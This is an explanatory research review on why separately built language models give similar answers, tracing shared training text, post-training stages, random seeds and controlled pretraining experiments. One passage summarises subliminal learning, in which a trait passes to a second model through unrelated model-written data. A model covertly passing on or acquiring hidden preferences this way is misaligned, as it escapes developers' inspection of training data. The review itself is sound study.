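Rewording a text makes little difference to how similarly models represent it. When Wu and Khosla gave one model the original sentences and the other paraphrases, the correlation between the two models' representational distances fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. Scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Some of the agreement does not depend on meaning, since the correlation was still 0.31 when both models were given the same lists of invented words.

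### From representation to answer

Similar representations do not guarantee similar answers, because a model has to turn its representation into an output. Suppose two copies of Model A in the invented example differ only in this last step. One outputs "yes" when the first number is positive, and the other when the second number is positive. Their representations are identical, but their answers differ on two of the four sentences. Conversely, Models A and B have no neighbours in common, yet both contain a number that they could use to classify correctly whether a sentence is about dogs. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which real models also behaved alike although their internal representations did not match.

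The measures can also miss differences that would change the answer to a question. Changes such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" cut Wu and Khosla's correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. But changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected it, though this reverses who gave the advice. Averaging over tokens probably blurs such differences in word order.

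Gabriel and colleagues found no clear evidence that a question's position in the shared space predicts whether Pythia will answer it correctly, beyond separating arithmetic from factual questions. For 90% of 48 questions, the nearest question had the same result, right or wrong, against 50% by chance. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of the 24 factual ones correctly, so the type of question explained this match. Among the factual questions alone, the figure was 83% against 77% by chance, which is not a significant difference. With only three wrong answers in that group, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

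Saha and colleagues found that when more image models gave a picture the same label, right or wrong, they also represented it more similarly. The picture's difficulty could explain both, since a clear photograph of a typical dog is easy to label and easy to represent. Difficulty can also explain why models share wrong answers on tests.

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) calculated CKA for 23 models on ordinary texts, then measured behaviour separately by having the models play eight games in 276 pairs. In one game, a model had to guess a secret word from its first letter and a one-word hint given by the model's partner. The predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. In creative tasks such as writing haiku, more similar pairs produced less novel work,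 though not every effect was statistically significant. The overall pattern held after they controlled for model size and differences in performance.

These results link representations to behaviour, but they don't show that one causes the other. The 276 pairs include each model playing with a copy of itself, and copies share their training and behavioural tendencies as well as their representations. CKA can also be low for closely related models. The lowest value, 0.106, was for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

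Researchers can also test which words in the prompt produce an answer. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) hid different combinations of words and measured how the odds of a chosen next token changed. In one prompt, having both "strong" and "spatial" multiplied the odds of "variation" by 2.4 (an increase of 0.87 in log-odds). Models often shared such patterns when predicting the same token from the same prompt, and the shared patterns tended to involve fewer words than those that weren't shared.

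Two models that picked word combinations at random would match more often on short patterns than on long ones, because ten words form 45 pairs but 252 groups of five. Lou and colleagues also chose the same token for both models, so their comparison shows how models can reach the same answer by similar routes, but not whether models with similar routes choose the same answer more often.

### Shared data or a shared world

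Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so similarity between them is weak evidence that each has learned the structure of the world. Comparing language models with models trained only on pictures avoids this overlap in training text. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 25 image models and 19 language models on pictures and their captions. They aligned each pair of models' representations with a single rotation, then checked whether the step from one input to another pointed in the same direction in both. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the two models' steps. "Concepts" are averages over many examples of one thing, such as dogs.

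| Models compared | Single pictures or captions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Two image models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| One of each | 0.31 | 0.49 |

For untrained models with random internal numbers, the cosine on single inputs was near 0, so the agreement does not come from the models' designs. Shang and colleagues also measured whether the gap between two models was the same for different inputs, but this measure failed the control because even untrained models scored high (0.87 to 0.96).

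The agreement also did not depend on the image models having learned from captions. CLIP, which trains on captioned pictures, scored 0.311 with Llama 3 8B. DINO scored 0.306, and because it trains on pictures alone, that score can't be the result of both models memorising the same sentences.

People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they use the same categories in both, so a distinction between dogs and cats that image and text models share could reflect the animals themselves or people's interest in them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, adds that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations. Comparisons with untrained models and tests on fresh inputs make chance an unlikely explanation for all of the alignment, but they don't show that the shared part is a model of reality.

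The gap between 0.31 for mixed pairs and 0.73 for two language models does not measure the effect of shared text either, because two language models read identical captions, whereas a picture contains details that its caption leaves out. When Koepke and colleagues gave language models longer descriptions, agreement with the image models rose until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two image models. Missing detail therefore explains only part of the gap, and the rest could come from shared text or from differences in how models learn from words and pictures. Separating these causes requires experiments that control the models' training data.

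## Training experiments that trace where shared answers come from

Comparing finished models can show that they agree, but not which part of their training made them agree. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (June 2026) tried to infer the cause from shared mistakes alone. Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 the same ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. The models answered 74.5% to 81.5% of the 3,000 questions correctly, and all four were wrong on 172.

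Independent errors at those rates would have produced only five or six such questions. The models also tended to answer "yes" or "no" too often about the same features, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between pairs of models. Fukui argues by elimination that the cause is the web text that all four learn from, because their developers, designs and post-training differ.

Some of the 172 errors are doubtful. In 75 of them, the models answered "yes" to whether people use the script for religion, where the answer key had "no". Fukui accepts that informed experts could disagree about that feature. The key also treats "right-to-left" as an error for Egyptian hieratic and demotic, although Egyptologists usually describe both scripts that way. Claude helped code the database behind the key, so one of the tested models also influenced the marking.

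Without the religion question, 97 unanimous errors remain, still far more than expected if the models erred independently. But question difficulty could explain some of them, and Fukui gave all four models identical prompts.

### Rival explanations

Several causes could make many models give the same answer, and more than one can operate at once. They predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction |
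|---|---|
| The models learned from the same web text | Base models already favour the answer, and a model trained without that text does not |
| Their post-training is similar | The answer becomes common only after the base stage, and changes with the fine-tuning data |
| They learned from other models' outputs | The answer is common in model-written training data, and models that learned from the same outputs agree most |
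| They apply the same habits to new cases | Models give the answer even if it appears nowhere in their training text |
| The prompt suggests the answer | Agreement falls when researchers reword the prompt |

Any of these could explain why five models all invented the same 104 package names. Rewording the prompt can test only the last explanation, and testing the others requires models whose training is known.

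### Following a model through its training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Parikh put the census's one-word questions to checkpoints from three open pipelines, 20 times each, and scored the answers in bits against those of the 105 models. A lower score means that the answers are more common among the other models. The pipelines use supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning.

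| Pipeline | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest change in every pipeline. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it raised the share of answers that matched the most common one from 23% to 54%, and the later stages raised it only to 57%.

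Part of this change comes from models learning to answer the question, since a base model may continue the text in some other way. Parikh therefore took about six popular answers per category and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to them. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but the most common answer's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%.

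Fine-tuning therefore strengthened preferences that mostly existed already, so similar post-training can't be the only cause of shared answers. But the result does not show whether those preferences came from human text or model outputs, because recent web text contains a lot of both.

"Serendipity", by contrast, never appeared among the OLMo 3.1 32B base model's 199 answers when asked to pick a word, so by the rule of three its true rate was probably below 1.5%. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, with 27 of 198 (14%). Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

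The word "serendipity" is rare in the fine-tuning data, appearing in 395 of 2.15 million examples. But in the examples that teach tool use, a simulated random-word tool returned it 21 times, more than any other word. A model wrote that tool's outputs, so OLMo may have learned to favor the word from another model. Parikh calls this link a correlation and proposes to test it by training a model with and without those examples.

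Even if the link is causal, it may not explain the commercial models' answers. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers from the 105 models but only 2% of those from the finished OLMo 3.1 32B, and the two smaller pipelines never produced it in 50 attempts at any stage.

Later training can also reduce agreement. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23. V3-0324 gave the same answer in all eight runs in 35 of 96 categories, compared with 7 for V3.2. Both models' training included reasoning text written by models, so such data does not by itself determine how conventional a model becomes.

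Some of the agreement arises only while a model is answering. Among 25 models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 1.54 bits with the default setting and 2.10 bits with reasoning off, even though the models' training was the same in both cases.

### Whether fine-tuning can create a favourite

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether fine-tuning data can create a favourite answer. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors excluded the five test topics and the images that models usually choose for them. The trained model still had a favourite image for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though its metaphors for hope were more varied. The fine-tuning taught only the format, so the favourites probably came from pretraining.

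Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic and repeated the training. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most for that topic, 48% to 92% of the model's new metaphors on the topic used that image too. When the added metaphor used the sixth most common image, 1% to 12% did. Odd food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the river remained the model's most common image for time.

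They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared answer but cannot introduce one. Their follow-up contradicts the second claim, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor after seeing five to seven copies of it. Seven copies are less than 1% of that small training set. A developer could reach a similar share by accident if one model wrote many of the examples, though it is unclear whether the share or the number of copies matters more.

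Base models can also converge without fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues began a prompt with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant might, and let three base models complete a metaphor. The table shows each model's most common image.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
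| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

The base models' agreement on doubt and language can't come from similar post-training, since they had none, but it could come from other models' outputs in their web training text. An opening that sounds like an assistant may steer a base model towards the chatbot replies in that text, and a plainer prompt gave more varied metaphors. In another test, example metaphors about nature shifted the answers towards images such as mist and seeds. A base model therefore seems to have several answers that could become its most common one, depending on the prompt or later training.

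Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in 15 random choices, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. They started the model's answer with one of 100 phrases, from "Drumroll..." to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 answers for each phrase. In the base models of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the favourite numbers changed with the phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, they were nearly the same for every phrase and resembled those the base model produced after one particular phrase. In most tasks, later training stages concentrated the answers further on the same numbers.

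Some of that resemblance comes from the method. Samanta and colleagues picked the closest match among 100 sets of base-model answers after seeing the fine-tuned model's answers, and the best of 100 candidates will often look close. They also found a phrase for which OLMo 2's base model matched the fine-tuned Tülu 3. This suggests the two base models have similar options, but the researchers chose that phrase in the same way. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would identify the match before fine-tuning.

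### Which stage reduces variety

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the similarity among a model's answers to DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share of questions on which all ten were alike. For Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, this share was 0.0% at the base stage, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% for Tülu 3, which also went through DPO.

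Liu's measure records only a complete loss of variety, so it can miss a large partial loss at an earlier stage. Entropy, which measures the average uncertainty about each token, fell from 1.175 to 1.055 during supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.776 during DPO. By this measure, both stages reduced variety, and DPO reduced it more.

Differences in training data may explain why studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of OLMo 3 7B through the same kinds of training with different data. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version on data from a wider range of sources. The table shows how the variety of meaning among each model's answers changed, in percentage points of the base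 model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct version than from the Think version, probably because the Think version already had little variety left. Six other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of its variety on average, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily cause a large loss.

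The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training data, because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. Fine-tuning on broader data therefore raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%. The −38 in the table is the net result of the loss inherited from the Think model and this partial recovery.

These two studies measure variety within one model, which can fall without the model's answers becoming more like those of other models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures of content, wording and format. Among the measures that changed significantly, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

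Qiu and colleagues also compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 stage by stage. The average distance between the embeddings of the two models' longer answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. DPO thus made these answers more similar in meaning, although it had little effect on how conventional the one-word answers were. Meanwhile, the models became less similar in their use of headings and stock openings and closings. The Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, so the two models may have converged partly because their preference data were similar.

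### Retraining with new random seeds

Most of these comparisons use one pretraining run per model, so they cannot separate the effect of the data from chance. A random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees its training text. Projects such as *PolyPythias* (2025) raised the concern that two models pretrained with different seeds may have nearly the same overall accuracy but disagree on individual answers. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) combined 25 sets of pretraining data with three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds, and compared pairs of models according to how much of their training they shared.

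If an answer recurs across pretraining seeds but not across datasets, the data are the likely cause. If it also recurs across datasets, the cause could be text the datasets share or anything else the models have in common, such as their design, post-training or prompt. Changing only the seed cannot show which text in a dataset leads to the answer.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show mathematically why the source of an error matters. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a particular question wrong, and researchers train three models on the same dataset with different seeds. If the error depends only on the seed, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If it depends only on which examples the dataset contains, that chance is 20%, and trying more seeds won't lower it.

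Only more data can fix a gap in the data. If one example in 1,000 covers a rare case, a random sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance. Models trained on the same web text can share such gaps even if their designs differ.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pick up traits from another model's outputs that contain no mention of those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues took a model with a trait, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal, and had it write unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on that data acquired the same trait, but mainly when both models came from the same base model.

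This could explain why models built on one base share an unusual answer, but it is less likely to explain agreement between models from separate developers. It also limits what researchers can learn by searching training data for a word, as Parikh did with "serendipity", because the data can give a model a preference for a word without containing it.

Researchers can test how a teacher model's trait passes to other models by fine-tuning two models on data the teacher generated, only one of which shares the teacher's base model. If only that model acquires the trait, a hidden signal in the data is the likely route. If both acquire it, the data's visible content is a more likely cause.

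### Adding chosen text during pretraining

The most direct way to test whether a text causes an answer is to train one model with the text and another without it. Pretraining a model for each question is expensive, so *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments in one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of them for the experiments, and compared the result with the original OLMo-2-1B.

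In one experiment, researchers added texts about invented but realistic entities to a model's training data. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts would appear. By the end of training, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about them. Because the facts were invented, the model could have learned them only from the added texts.

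The number of copies matters in pretraining too. In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk put the answers to benchmark questions in a model's pretraining data. Four copies raised the model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points.

A third experiment shows why an exact text search can miss the source of an answer. The model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although none appeared in that exact form in its training data. So failing to find an invented package name in the training text doesn't prove that the name came from a general naming habit.

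Running ten experiments together could let one affect another's result. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this by taking partly trained models and continuing to train them on the experiments' data, and found negligible interactions. They also reproduced results from five earlier studies that had used separate training runs.

None of the ten experiments tested whether separate models would come to give the same answer. To find out, researchers could train two models of different designs, each with and without texts that recommend an invented package. If both models recommend the package only after training on those texts, shared data are enough to produce the same answer. If they recommend it even without the texts, the name probably comes from a common naming habit or from the prompt, and rewording the prompt would help show which.

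Such an experiment would show what can cause models to agree, but not what caused the agreement on the 104 package names in Churilov's study. To find that out, researchers would also need to know the five commercial models' training data, which the developers have not published.
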